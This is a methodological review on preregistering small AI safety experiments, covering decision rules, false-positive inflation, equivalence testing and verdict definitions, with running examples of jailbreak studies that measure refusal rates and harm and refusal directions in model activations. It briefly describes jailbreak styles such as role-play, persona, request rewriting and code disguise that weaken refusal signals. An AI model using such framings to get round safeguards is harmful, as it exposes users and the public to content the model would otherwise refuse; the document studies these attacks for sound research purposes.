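# Preregistered decision rules for small AI safety experiments: pass thresholds, split-half stability and the reporting of null or ambiguous results

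## Small safety experiments and why their analysis is fixed in advance

Preregistration means making a dated, unalterable record of an experiment's hypotheses, methods and decision rules before anyone has seen the relevant data. Medical researchers adopted it for clinical trials, and psychologists took it up in the 2010s after many published findings failed to replicate. In AI safety, it suits a common kind of small study in which a researcher tests one language model on a few dozen prompts, changes something about the prompts or the model's internal state, and checks whether the model handles harmful requests differently. Such a study involves many choices about what to measure and where, and a researcher who makes them after seeing the data can find an effect where none exists. A decision rule settles these choices beforehand by stating in writing which verdict follows from each possible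 result.

### Two typical experiments

One typical experiment measures a chat model's behaviour. A researcher collects, say, 50 harmful requests and sends each to the model twice, once plainly and once inside a jailbreak. A jailbreak is wording, such as a role-play, meant to make the model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The refusal rate is the share of responses in which the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share of jailbreak responses that contain the harmful content requested. If the model refuses 46 of the plain requests and 36 of the jailbreak versions, the refusal rate falls from 92% to 72%.

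Harmful compliance and refusal rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can also ramble, change the subject or answer a harmless version of the question. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reported them separately, and they did not always change by the same amount. One intervention on a group of attention heads (the components that carry information between words) cut harmful compliance by 55.5 percentage points and raised refusal by 60.2. A net increase of almost 5 points in refusals therefore came from responses that had been neither.

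One way to score responses is to search them for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. This is repeatable and takes little compute, but it misses refusals in unusual words and counts responses that apologise and then comply as refusals. Many researchers instead use an automated judge, a second language model that reads and labels each response. But Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points to evidence of systematic bias in these judges and of labels that change with the judge's version.

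In the other typical experiment, researchers look inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list is a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Every layer adds its own contributions to the token's vector from the layer below, and this running total is called the residual stream.

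To estimate a direction, the researcher picks a layer and a token position, averages the activations there over a set of harmful prompts, does the same for a set of harmless prompts, and subtracts:

d = mean(activations on harmful prompts) − mean(activations on harmless prompts)

This is the difference in means. The projection of a new activation a onto d, written (a · d)/‖d‖, gives how far a lies along that direction. The experiment then applies a manipulation, such as a jailbreak framing, and measures whether the projections change. Such experiments also often use cosine similarity and steering. Cosine similarity, (u · v)/(‖u‖‖v‖), compares two directions regardless of their length. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs, to test whether the direction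 has a causal influence on behaviour, which a projection alone cannot show.

Zhao and colleagues' study is a good example of a small safety experiment. In three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they read a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the whole input, after the special tokens that the chat format appends. They found that certain jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place. *HARC* (2026) reports less uniform results across three attack methods. A persona framing raised projections on the harm direction and lowered them on the refusal direction, a method that rewrites the request did the reverse, and one that disguises the request as code lowered both. An experiment with a single framing therefore provides evidence about that framing, but not much about jailbreaks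 in general.

### Twenty-four analyses of one dataset

Suppose that the researcher has saved activations from 4 layers and 3 token positions, and has 2 automated judges whose labels determine which framed prompts count as successful jailbreaks and so enter the comparison. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible analyses of the same data. Suppose also that the framing in fact does nothing to the projections. A test at the 5% level then has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the 24 tests were independent, the chance that all of them found nothing would be 0.95^24, or about 29%. The chance of at least one false positive would be

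1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 71%.

Real analyses are not independent. Neighbouring layers share most of a residual stream, the token positions come from the same prompts, and both judges read the same responses. An unusual sample of prompts will therefore skew many of the 24 analyses at once. For ordinary two-sided tests on roughly normal data, this dependence can only lower the 71% chance, which falls to 5% in the extreme case where all 24 analyses are copies of one another.

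Correlations among the 24 analyses lower the chance of at least one false positive, but nobody knows those correlations beforehand. If the analyses carried as much separate information as 8 independent ones, the chance would be about 34%. The expected number of false positives would still be 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, so they would occur in fewer experiments but in larger groups. An experiment with any false positives would have about 3.5 of them on average (1.2 / 0.34), perhaps in adjacent layers and under both judges, and a reader could easily mistake that for a robust finding.

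None of these choices is a formality:

- Token position. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) read a harm direction at the instruction's last token, as a control for a refusal direction. The projections turned out to depend partly on which token happened to end the instruction, and the study dropped the comparison.
- Prompt format. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering directions from the same samples with seven styles of prompt. The cosine similarities between the resulting directions ran from 0.07 to 0.86, that is, from nearly perpendicular to closely aligned.
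- The text around the request. When Zhao and colleagues changed only the chat formatting, the refusal rate of Llama 3 Instruct 8B on the same harmful instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

Some choices that depend on the data are sensible for exploration. For activations during the model's response, *HARC* measured each category of prompt at the token where its projection peaked, on the grounds that attacks express harm and refusal at different points. This may well be the right way to see the pattern, but using it as a test would require care, because the highest value over many positions exceeds the value at a position chosen beforehand even when the data are pure noise.

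The standard demonstration of the problem is *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), which showed that flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data pushes the false-positive rate far above the nominal 5%. It used 15,000 simulations in which no effect existed and the researcher had a few common kinds of flexibility. With two outcome measures that correlated at 0.5, and the option of testing either one or their average, the false-positive rate was 9.5%; three independent tests would have given 14.3%. Adding ten observations per group when the first test was not significant gave 7.7%. Combining both options with the freedom to adjust for a further variable and to drop one of three conditions raised the rate to 61%.

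Simmons and colleagues then ran a study with real people and reported that students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard another song (p = .040). The published numbers were true, but the first version of the report left out a third song, many other questions the students were asked, and the fact that the result was not significant (p = .33) without an adjustment for the age of each student's father.

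A researcher can have this problem without running all 24 analyses. Someone who plots the projections by layer, sees a gap at layer 13 and tests only that layer has run one test, but would have tested layer 9 if the gap had appeared there. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths. It also makes correcting the significance level afterwards unreliable. Dividing 5% by 24 keeps the overall error rate at or below 5% however the analyses are correlated, but the researcher has to know that there were 24 possible analyses. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect, and an experiment with a few dozen prompts already has little sensitivity. Naming one of the 24 analyses beforehand keeps the rate at 5% without a correction.

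Language models give researchers more ways to run an experiment and make it easier to try many of them. Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull later estimates towards it. She combined nine models with different choices of system prompt, anchor, delivery, question and treatment of outliers to produce 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. The results ranged from reverse anchoring to no anchoring to effects well above the human range. Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and draws no conclusion about anchoring itself, but a researcher could have reported any of these results from a design that looked respectable.

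Vaccaro raises an objection from the economist John Horton and colleagues that there is little point in registering an experiment that costs a dollar, takes half a minute and can be rerun by anyone. Rerunning it on new prompts is a good response to a doubtful result, but it only helps if someone does it and keeps the analysis fixed. The low cost also lets a researcher try fifteen framings and report only the fifteenth. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because it reproduces only the version the researcher kept.

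### From trial registries to registered reports

Clinical trial registries date from the 1960s and were originally meant to help doctors recruit patients. Their value against publication bias, the tendency of null results to stay unpublished, became clear only later, as Maziarz recounts in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* ClinicalTrials.gov, the large American registry, opened in 2000. At first, a registration could omit the primary outcome and the analysis, so researchers could still make most of their analytic choices after seeing the data.

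Psychologists came to preregistration through their field's replication crisis. When a 2015 project repeated a large set of published psychology studies, 36% of the replications produced significant results, compared with 97% of the originals. In their 2011 paper, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn asked authors to disclose how they had set their sample size and to list every measure, condition and exclusion, but did not propose preregistration. In December 2015 they launched AsPredicted, a website that turns the answers to eight questions into a time-stamped page. By 2018 they firmly advocated preregistration, because readers can verify a dated plan but not an author's account of what he intended (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018).

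*Registered Reports* (Chambers, 2013) moved peer review to before data collection. A journal reviews the question, methods and planned analysis, and accepts the paper in principle. The researchers then carry out the study as approved, and the journal publishes it whatever the result, subject to quality checks. The neuroscience journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013 and asked for a statistical power of at least 90%, meaning at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect if it exists. That is demanding for researchers used to samples of a few dozen.

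*The preregistration revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2018) gives the general argument for fixing an analysis in advance. It distinguishes prediction, which uses new data to test an idea, from postdiction, which uses existing data to generate one. These are more commonly called confirmatory and exploratory analysis. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher specifies the plan before seeing the relevant data, so the p-value keeps its usual meaning. All other analysis is exploratory. Sweeping all the layers on one set of prompts to find where a harm direction separates best is exploratory, and it is necessary because nobody can guess the layer. Testing that layer on prompts not used to choose it is confirmatory, provided the researcher also fixed the rest of the analysis in advance. Nosek and colleagues insist that preregistration does not favor either kind of analysis and only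 makes clear which is which.

There is limited evidence that preregistration works. Nosek and colleagues cite a sharp drop in positive results among a sample of clinical trials once registration of primary outcomes became compulsory, but they concede that there was not yet enough experimental evidence to establish that preregistration makes results more reproducible. Maziarz finds the later evidence mixed, partly because researchers follow their plans loosely. In one survey, researchers failed to report all their registered hypotheses in about half of preregistered psychology experiments. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* also argues that valid statistical inference does not require preregistration. That seems right as far as it goes, since a researcher who ran all 24 analyses, reported all 24 and modelled their correlation properly could draw valid inferences without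 it. But readers would have to trust that there were 24 analyses and not 60, and a dated plan is the easiest way to remove that doubt.

### The order of work and the four verdicts

A preregistered experiment runs in a fixed order: plan, validity gates, primary outcome, report. The plan records the hypothesis, the materials and the decision rule. It also names one primary outcome, which is the measurement that decides the verdict, and sets the smallest effect that would matter for the question, called the smallest effect of interest. For the jailbreak comparison above, the primary outcome might be the fall in refusal rate as scored by one named judge, and the smallest effect of interest might be 10 percentage points.

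Validity gates are checks that must pass before anyone interprets the main result. If the model already complies with most of the plain requests, a framing has little room to lower the refusal rate. If a judge disagrees badly with human readers, its counts mean little. If a direction estimated from one half of the prompts differs greatly from the one estimated from the other half, movement along it has no clear meaning. The gates come first because people judge an instrument less strictly once it has produced the result they hoped for.

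The primary outcome then leads to one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | What the experiment showed |
|---|---|
| Supported | An effect large enough to matter |
| Negligible | Any effect is too small to matter |
| Inconclusive | Neither of these |
| Not tested | A validity gate failed |

On its own, "we found no effect" could describe any of the last three rows. Suppose the refusal rate falls by 4 points over 50 requests. The true fall could be zero or well over 10 points, so the verdict is inconclusive. The same fall over several thousand requests might justify a verdict of negligible. If the judge failed its gate, the fall isn't evidence either way. The report includes the verdict the rule assigns, every planned analysis and any departure from the plan. It labels any analysis the researcher thought of later as exploratory.

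## Writing, freezing and amending the plan

A plan is complete when a second researcher could run the experiment from it and reach the same verdict without asking the author anything. That is hard, partly because people don't notice all the choices they make. Maziarz describes a study of Dutch medical researchers who made some decisions in a registered trial without considering any alternative, and so could not have registered them. A checklist helps by naming choices that a researcher would otherwise leave to habit or software defaults.

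### What the plan contains

The following items cover an experiment that measures refusals, reads a direction from the activations, or does both.

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The expected effect, its sign, and the model and kind of prompt it concerns |
| Primary outcome | One formula, such as the refusal rate on plain requests minus the rate on framed ones |
| Prompts and exclusions | Every prompt word for word, and the rule for empty, garbled or cut-off responses |
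| Model version | The exact checkpoint, or the dated identifier and the dates of access |
| System prompt | The full text, or a statement that there is none, and the chat format |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, random seed, maximum length, responses per prompt, retries |
| Layer and token position | One of each, with the way the researcher chose them |
| Judge | Its version, its instructions, and what happens when it gives no usable label |
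| Analysis code | The script that turns raw responses into a verdict |
| Validity gates | Each check, its cut-off, and what a failure means |
| Thresholds | The values that separate the verdicts |
| Published sentences | One sentence for each of the four verdicts |

The name "GPT-4" does not identify a version, and even a dated identifier may not be enough, because a company can change how a hosted model behaves without renaming it. Vaccaro therefore recommends keeping complete logs of inputs and outputs. For a model with downloadable weights, she recommends that the plan give the hash of the checkpoint (a short fingerprint of the file) and any quantization (rounding of the weights to save memory). She also cites evidence that the random seed and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, can change whether a model refuses, so an experiment on refusals should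 set both rather than rely on the software's defaults.

Exclusions need particular care. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) provide a template in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that defines the outcome as a formula over valid responses and states what makes a response invalid. In their own experiment, they reran an invalid response once with the same settings, dropped it if it failed again, and discarded any model with more than 50% invalid responses. Many studies of language models treat refusals as missing data, but refusals are the outcome in a jailbreak experiment, so an exclusion rule borrowed from those studies could remove the effect. The plan should also say how to count a response that a company's filter blocks, and whether a plain request stays in the analysis when its framed version yields no usable response.

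Ambiguous wording can matter as much as a missing item. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 12 published claims and counted how many fell below a planning threshold. Its frozen plan called for the count at a margin of 2 percentage points, "and at the claim's own margin when it states one". The team read this as a choice between two margins and used a separate margin for each claim, which raised the count from 1 to 5. A further ruling reduced the count to 4, which remained in the published version for ten days. The team then realised that none of the audited sources stated a margin, so the extra clause had never applied.

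Writing the analysis script before the freeze and running it on invented data exposes many such gaps, because each clause must be given a single meaning before it can be coded. It also shows whether the rule could ever return the hoped-for verdict. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, studied groups of 32 language-model agents that read some of one another's messages and judge whether a claim is true. He predicted that groups would stop getting stuck on the wrong answer once a parameter that rises as agents read fewer messages passed 0.435. The registered test was whether wrong consensus fell below 20% of runs. But the prediction assumed unlimited rounds of discussion, and the experiment had eight. When Fukushima simulated his own theory for eight rounds, wrong consensus fell below 20% only at 0.63. The prediction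 failed mainly for another reason, but the test could not have confirmed it near 0.435 even if the theory had been right. Running the same simulation before the freeze would have revealed the problem.

The last item, the published sentences, takes ten minutes and prevents a good deal of later bargaining. For the role-play example with a smallest effect of interest of 10 points, they might read:

- Supported: "The framing lowered this model's refusal rate by enough to matter."
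- Negligible: "If the framing lowered the refusal rate at all, it did so by less than 10 points."
- Inconclusive: "The experiment could not tell whether the framing lowers the refusal rate by 10 points."
- Not tested: "The judge disagreed with human readers too often for the experiment to test the framing."

A researcher who dislikes one of these sentences should change the design now. If the inconclusive sentence seems too dull to publish, for example, the experiment probably needs more prompts.

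### What a pilot may decide

A pilot is a trial run before the plan is frozen. Researchers may use it to settle almost any design choice, including the layer, the token position, the judge's instructions, the maximum response length and the wording of the framing. Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose how many versions of the prompt they tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen wordings is acceptable, but readers should know that the registered one may have been chosen because it gave the expected result.

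The confirmatory run cannot reuse prompts from the pilot. Suppose that a researcher measures 12 combinations of layer and token position on 25 pilot prompts and keeps the one with the largest gap. Some of that gap is due to chance. If the framing has no effect and the 12 measurements are independent, the largest gap will be on average 1.6 standard errors above zero. Now the researcher tests this combination on 50 prompts, 25 of them from the pilot. The reused prompts still contain the chance gap, so a one-sided test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 27% of the time. With 50 new prompts the rate is 5%. As with the 24 analyses, correlation between layers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Light paraphrases of pilot prompts don't count as new either, since a model is likely to respond to them much as it did to the originals.

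A pilot should also use the full set-up of the main experiment. Fukushima first picked 17 claims on which the model, given a bare prompt, leaned only slightly towards either answer. Once he added the persona and the space for other agents' messages, the leanings spread over a range of 3.5 on the log-odds scale and averaged 0.94 in favour of the correct answer, or odds of about 2.6 to 1, so he had to recalibrate the claims for the group experiment. Similarly, a layer chosen without a system prompt may be a poor choice once one is added.

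Some decisions have to wait for data, but a plan can state in advance how they will be made. In Vaccaro's example, researchers run a pilot, then use longer context if accuracy is below 20% or harder items from a backup set if it is above 90%. The plan for a jailbreak experiment could specify switching to a second set of requests if the model refuses fewer than 80% of the plain ones.

### Proving when the plan was written

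Freezing a plan means storing it so that any later change can be detected. The easiest way is to compute its hash, commonly with a standard method called SHA-256. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, so a matching hash shows that the text is the same. But the hash doesn't record when the plan was written, so someone could write and hash a plan after seeing the results and claim that it was older.

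Two papers from 2026 are open about this weakness. Fukushima wrote his predictions and criteria to files before collecting the data and recorded each file's timestamp and hash in the project's repository. He describes these as "local records, not a third-party registry". *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well an AI judge notices a robot's failures, also reports local protocols, dated or locked with a hash, and no external registry. Readers can see what the authors say they planned but have to trust them about the order of events. A local record also can't show how many plans there were, so an author could freeze five plans with five thresholds and publish the one that fits.

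*LuthorSQL* (2026), on a model that turns questions into database queries, shows how little a private log may establish. By its own record, the team registered one experiment at 00:12 and had the first result at 00:19. It added another experiment's registration to the repository together with the results. The team discloses all this in the paper and commits to using an external registry in future.

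A commit in Git, the version-control software most programmers use, stores a dated snapshot of a set of files. The date comes from the author's computer, and authors can rewrite the history, so a commit that never leaves that computer proves little more than a hash does. Pushing the commit to a public site before the run is much better, because other people can copy the files and the site may keep its own record of receiving them. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), an interpretability study of errors in mathematics, put the plan, the untouched test data and the prediction targets into one commit for each model and pushed it before that model's test run. One frozen plan still had "DRAFT" at the top, so the paper had to explain that the commit counted as the freeze.

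Researchers can automate the check that a plan hasn't changed. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) recomputed each plan's hash at every commit, a calculation that readers can repeat. Such checks need testing. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports that a script written to block publication of any result without an earlier plan was not enabled in any of the project's settings files. The paper therefore calls its Git timestamp "a record, not a gate".

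Depositing the plan with a third party, such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework (OSF), gives it a date that the author cannot change. For most small experiments this is the best choice, since it is free and adds perhaps half an hour. Safety researchers who do not want to publish working jailbreaks can put the hash of the prompt file in the public registration and show the file itself only to reviewers.

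A registered report dates the plan and also sends it to reviewers, who might catch a criterion that cannot be met in eight rounds. The review delays the experiment by weeks or months, which is a problem if a company is about to withdraw the model.

### Amendments and deviations

An amendment changes the plan before the researcher has seen the data it affects. A deviation is a departure from the plan in the actual experiment. Both belong in a dated list at the end of the document, with the original text left as it was. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* follows this practice, and each entry in its list records whether the team had inspected results before making the decision. That is the most useful column, because the same change can be harmless or fatal depending on what the researcher knew. For the role-play experiment, a table of deviations could look like this:

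| Change | What the researcher had seen | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The company withdraws the judge's version. The researcher uses its successor and repeats the check against human labels. | No labels from the main run | The confirmatory claim stands |
| A bug cuts responses off at 50 tokens instead of the planned 500. The researcher fixes it and reruns every prompt in both conditions. | Raw responses, but no refusal rates | The claim stands, and the report describes both runs |
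| The first judge finds a fall of 4 points. The researcher switches to another judge, which finds 12. | The primary outcome | The change voids the confirmatory claim for the new figure, and the first judge's result decides the verdict |

The second judge in the last row may be better than the first. The researcher can say so and report its figure as exploratory, but would probably not have looked for a better judge if the first judge's figure had been 12 points.

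Methodologists disagree about how far researchers may deviate from a plan. Daniël Lakens, whose argument Maziarz summarises, holds that a deviation can make a conclusion more valid, for instance when an assumption behind the planned test turns out to be false. Mark Rubin replies that readers can use a plan to judge how severe a test was only if deviations are not allowed. Reporting the planned analysis alongside the changed one meets much of Rubin's concern, because readers can see how the change affected the verdict. This is not always possible, for example when the planned judge no longer exists.

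Guan and colleagues registered a test of whether a map of the judge's errors would predict which robot failures the judge later missed. The map did worse than a simple baseline, with a prediction error of 0.383 against 0.342. They report that the test failed, and also that leaving out one of the eight settings would have reversed the comparison. Looking more closely at the data, they noticed that the misses seemed to involve cubes that the robot was still holding below the rim of a tray. This idea came from the data, so they were right to register a new experiment to test it. In that experiment, the judge wrongly accepted 148 of 160 cases below the rim and none of 160 above it.

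In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) study the prompts and settings around language models. They registered the fourth of their studies with OSF, but did not commit certain hashes, apparently of the inputs as sent to the model, before the first replication run. The omission may not have affected the results, but without the hashes a reader cannot confirm that the inputs stayed the same. Xu and Chen label every result of that study descriptive.

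### Preregistering for the next model

Even an accurate timestamp does not show that the plan came before the experiment. A researcher who has the model weights can try every version of the experiment, register the one that worked and then run it again. Vaccaro's template includes a signed statement that data collection has not begun. She concedes that researchers can lie, but argues that a record makes lying riskier.

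Thomas and colleagues propose a way to prevent researchers from falsely claiming that they registered an analysis before seeing the results. The researcher develops the analysis on current models, registers it with a precise description of which future models are eligible, and runs the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody outside the company developing that model could have tuned the analysis to it.

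To test the idea, they used two tasks in which any positive finding had to be false. In the first, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The authors presumed people had written them all, since public chatbots did not yet exist. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories, which was the later day in about half the pairs. The authors ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to pick the later day in at least 53% of pairs. They then checked whether the same combination also succeeded on the next model released.

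The hack usually failed to carry over: it failed in 17 of 23 cases in the review task (73.9%, 95% CI 53.5% to 87.5%) and in 32 of 44 cases in the diet task (72.7%, 95% CI 58.2% to 83.7%). The authors also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI's Grok 4.20 came out. Of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model, one worked on Grok. In a hypothetical case where a cheat registers the most promising combination, the protocol still stopped at least 60% of hacks.

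These percentages look less impressive beside the base rates, which can be calculated from the published results. In the diet task, 44 of 184 valid results (24%) reached the 53% mark. Combinations that had succeeded on one model succeeded on the next 27% of the time. Tuning to the old model therefore brought almost no advantage on the new one, as the protocol intends. But about a quarter of results still passed because the threshold was low. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. The authors deliberately chose a sensitive threshold and note that a 5% significance level would need 59%. In the review task, the base rate was 12%, but combinations that had succeeded on one model succeeded on the next 26% of the time, so some of the tuning did carry over. Waiting for the next model protects against tuning, but the researcher still needs a sound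 threshold.

The protocol is harder to use in experiments that need open weights. Thomas and colleagues reached all their models through an API, which returns text but no activations. The median wait in their sample was about ten days, but fewer releases have open weights, belong to a certain model family and fit on one graphics card. A direction estimated in one model also can't be reused in another, whose layers may differ in number and width. Researchers would have to register a procedure instead, such as estimating the direction in each new model from a fixed set of prompts and choosing the layer by a stated rule on prompts kept out of the test.

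A more serious problem is that a real effect in one model may be absent from the next. In the diet data, the next model detected planted true differences about as often as a second measurement with the same model did, but those differences were in the diaries, where any competent model can find them. The effect of a jailbreak is a property of the model being tested. If a framing lowers refusals in one model but not in its successor, the first result may have been false, or the company may have trained the new model to resist the framing. A claim about how one named model represents harm cannot be tested on a different model.

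For such claims, new prompts on the same model are the practical substitute. Researchers who want to generalise can freeze a separate plan for each of several open models before that model's test run, using what they learned from the earlier models, as *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* did. This still relies on their honesty, since the models already exist. Xu and Chen used a similar freeze and call the next-model protocol a stronger standard, because their own procedure fixed the rules but did not rule out tuning to a particular model.

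### Whether preregistration improves inference

The most striking evidence comes from *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021), which compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Vaccaro takes results like this as early evidence that the reforms are working. However, some of the gap may arise because the promise of publication attracts replications and doubtful hypotheses, which would produce more null results under any system. It is hard to believe that this explains all 52 percentage points, but researchers were not randomly assigned to a format.

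The mixed evidence on ordinary preregistration may partly reflect differences in how detailed the plans are. Maziarz cites a comparison of field experiments in economics in which sufficiently detailed analysis plans were associated with less p-hacking, the practice of varying an analysis until it gives a significant result. He also cites a review of 300 psychology papers in which plans often lacked methodological detail and researchers frequently departed from them without saying so. In another sample of 27 studies, only one reported all its deviations. Lakens concludes that it is too early to tell whether preregistration reduces bias, because so many researchers have only partly implemented it.

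A different objection is that preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that a result is credible when a good theory explains it, and that correct use of significance tests cannot make up for a poor theory. This applies to much small-scale safety work. "The jailbreak will change the projection onto the harm direction" is a weak prediction even if it is registered, because almost any account of jailbreaks would allow it. The usual reply is that testing a theory requires predictions made in advance, so preregistration and better theory support each other. In Fukushima's study, for example, the theory predicted a specific number, the registered prediction failed, and he had to find out why. He traced the failure to how the wording of a claim biases the model before it processes any messages, and then registered a further experiment on that effect.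 He would have learned less from a vaguer prediction, which might have passed.

Maziarz's own objection is that preregistration does not stop a field as a whole from producing contradictory results. Because results often depend on small design choices and journals reward novelty, teams can each register a slightly different design in the hope of a new result, which he calls pre-hacking. The literature will then fill with contradictions even if every plan is honest and every p-value is correct. If 20 teams test an effect that does not exist, one of them should find it at the 5% level. Jailbreak research seems especially exposed because there are so many framings and models to choose from. Preregistration still helps, though it is insufficient, because without it each of the 20 teams could also search within its own data for a positive result.

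Vaccaro proposes registering several designs at once, because any single design is arbitrary. The researcher lists the models, prompt variants and settings in the plan, specifies how to combine them, and commits to reporting all of them. In a small experiment, the researcher could use three framings and two judges and count the hypothesis as supported only if all six combinations pass. This rule will miss some real effects that a single well-chosen test would have found. A researcher who thinks it too strict can register the average of the six instead.

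## Setting thresholds and defining each verdict

The most familiar decision rule calls a hypothesis supported if p is below .05 and unsupported otherwise. This rule is easy to preregister, but a p-value above .05 does not distinguish a negligible effect from an inconclusive result. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. A p-value below .05 is also ambiguous, because with enough prompts even a fall of half a percentage point in the refusal rate will be significant.

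### From a confidence interval to a verdict

A better rule compares a confidence interval with both zero and the smallest effect of interest. In the role-play example, the smallest effect of interest was 10 percentage points, and the number of refusals fell from 46 to 36 out of 50. Suppose that 12 requests changed from refused to not refused and 2 changed the other way. If b requests change in one direction and c in the other, out of n, the standard error of the fall is roughly

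√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which here is about 7 points. The 90% confidence interval is 20 ± 1.645 × 7, or 8.5 to 31.5 points. The rule then assigns the first verdict that applies:

1. Not tested, if a validity gate failed.
2. Supported, if the whole interval lies above 10 points.
3. Negligible, if the whole interval lies between −10 and 10 points.
4. Inconclusive, in every other case.

The verdict is inconclusive, even though the measured fall was 20 points. The experiment shows that the framing lowers refusals, but the true fall could be 9 points, which the researcher said beforehand would not matter.

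The plan also needs to cover the case where the framing makes the model refuse more often. If the hypothesis concerns only falls, the researcher can drop the lower limit of −10 and test only whether the fall is smaller than 10 points. Lakens calls this a test for inferiority. A clear rise of 25 points would then count as negligible, so the plan should require the researcher to report any rise.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

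No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, but equivalence testing can show that it is too small to matter. The method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. It usually takes the form of two one-sided tests (TOST). The researcher tests one null hypothesis that the score falls by 10 points or more and another that it rises by 10 points or more. A researcher who rejects both can conclude that any change is smaller than 10 points.

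Suppose that the researcher uses 300 requests, of which 45 change from refused to not refused and 30 change the other way. The fall is 5 points, with a standard error of about 2.9. The two tests are

(5 − 10) / 2.9 = −1.72, p = .04

(5 + 10) / 2.9 = 5.17, p < .001.

Both p-values are below .05, so the effect is negligible. The 90% interval, from 0.2 to 9.8, leads to the same verdict because it lies inside the band, but the 95% interval, from −0.7 to 10.7, extends outside it.

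The 90% interval is the right one because each test is one-sided. The upper end of the interval is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, and it falls below 10 exactly when the one-sided test against 10 gives p < .05. The lower end corresponds to the other test in the same way. The error rate for the two tests together is still at most 5%, because the true effect cannot be both a large fall and a large rise, so at most one of the two rejections can be wrong. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the interval and the test as two ways of expressing the same decision.

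These calculations assume that the estimate is roughly normally distributed, which may not be true in small samples. For correlations, *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* reports that TOST misses its intended error rate when both the sample and the band are small.

With few prompts, a verdict of "negligible" may be impossible. If 14 of the 50 requests had changed, seven in each direction, the estimated fall would be zero, but the 90% interval would run from about −12 to 12 percentage points, so the verdict would still be "inconclusive".

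Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, had this problem with a narrower band. They tested whether extra reasoning makes language models read words literally, so that "some students passed" no longer suggests that others failed. They planned to treat changes within ±3 percentage points as equivalent to zero. On 95 questions about indirect answers, reasoning changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy by only −0.4 points, but the 95% interval ran from −7.2 to 6.8. On a larger set of questions about word pairs such as "good" and "excellent", they could show equivalence in only 2 of 42 models. Some of the other 40 changed by far more than 3 points, while others changed very little but had intervals too wide to show equivalence.

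### What "supported" should mean

The rule above calls an effect supported only if the whole interval lies beyond the smallest effect of interest. Many researchers use a looser definition, in which the interval only has to exclude zero. With a standard error of 7 points, the looser definition requires an observed fall of at least 11.5 points, and the strict one requires at least 21.5.

The strict test misses many real effects. If the true fall is 20 points, the experiment passes the looser test about 89% of the time and the strict test about 42%. The true fall would have to be about 27 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of passing the strict test.

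The looser definition establishes only the direction of the effect. A true fall of 5 points would pass about 18% of the time, and only when the observed fall was at least 11.5 points, more than double the true one. In larger experiments, the same result can also meet both the looser definition and the test for negligible effects. The 5-point fall over 300 requests had an interval of 0.2 to 9.8, which excludes zero but lies inside the band. Tomek and colleagues read such a result as a real difference that may be too small to matter, and *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a psychology study of whether repeating an opinion makes it seem truer, treats it the same way. A plan that uses the looser definition should therefore give "negligible" priority and drop the words "by enough to matter" from the published sentence for "supported".

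A common compromise requires the estimate to reach a minimum size and its interval to exclude zero. Kou and colleagues similarly required a change of at least 5 points and 95% intervals with and without reasoning that did not overlap. The minimum size prevents tiny effects from passing in large samples. But an estimate can reach 5 points when the true effect is only 3, so a pass does not show that the true effect is as large as the threshold.

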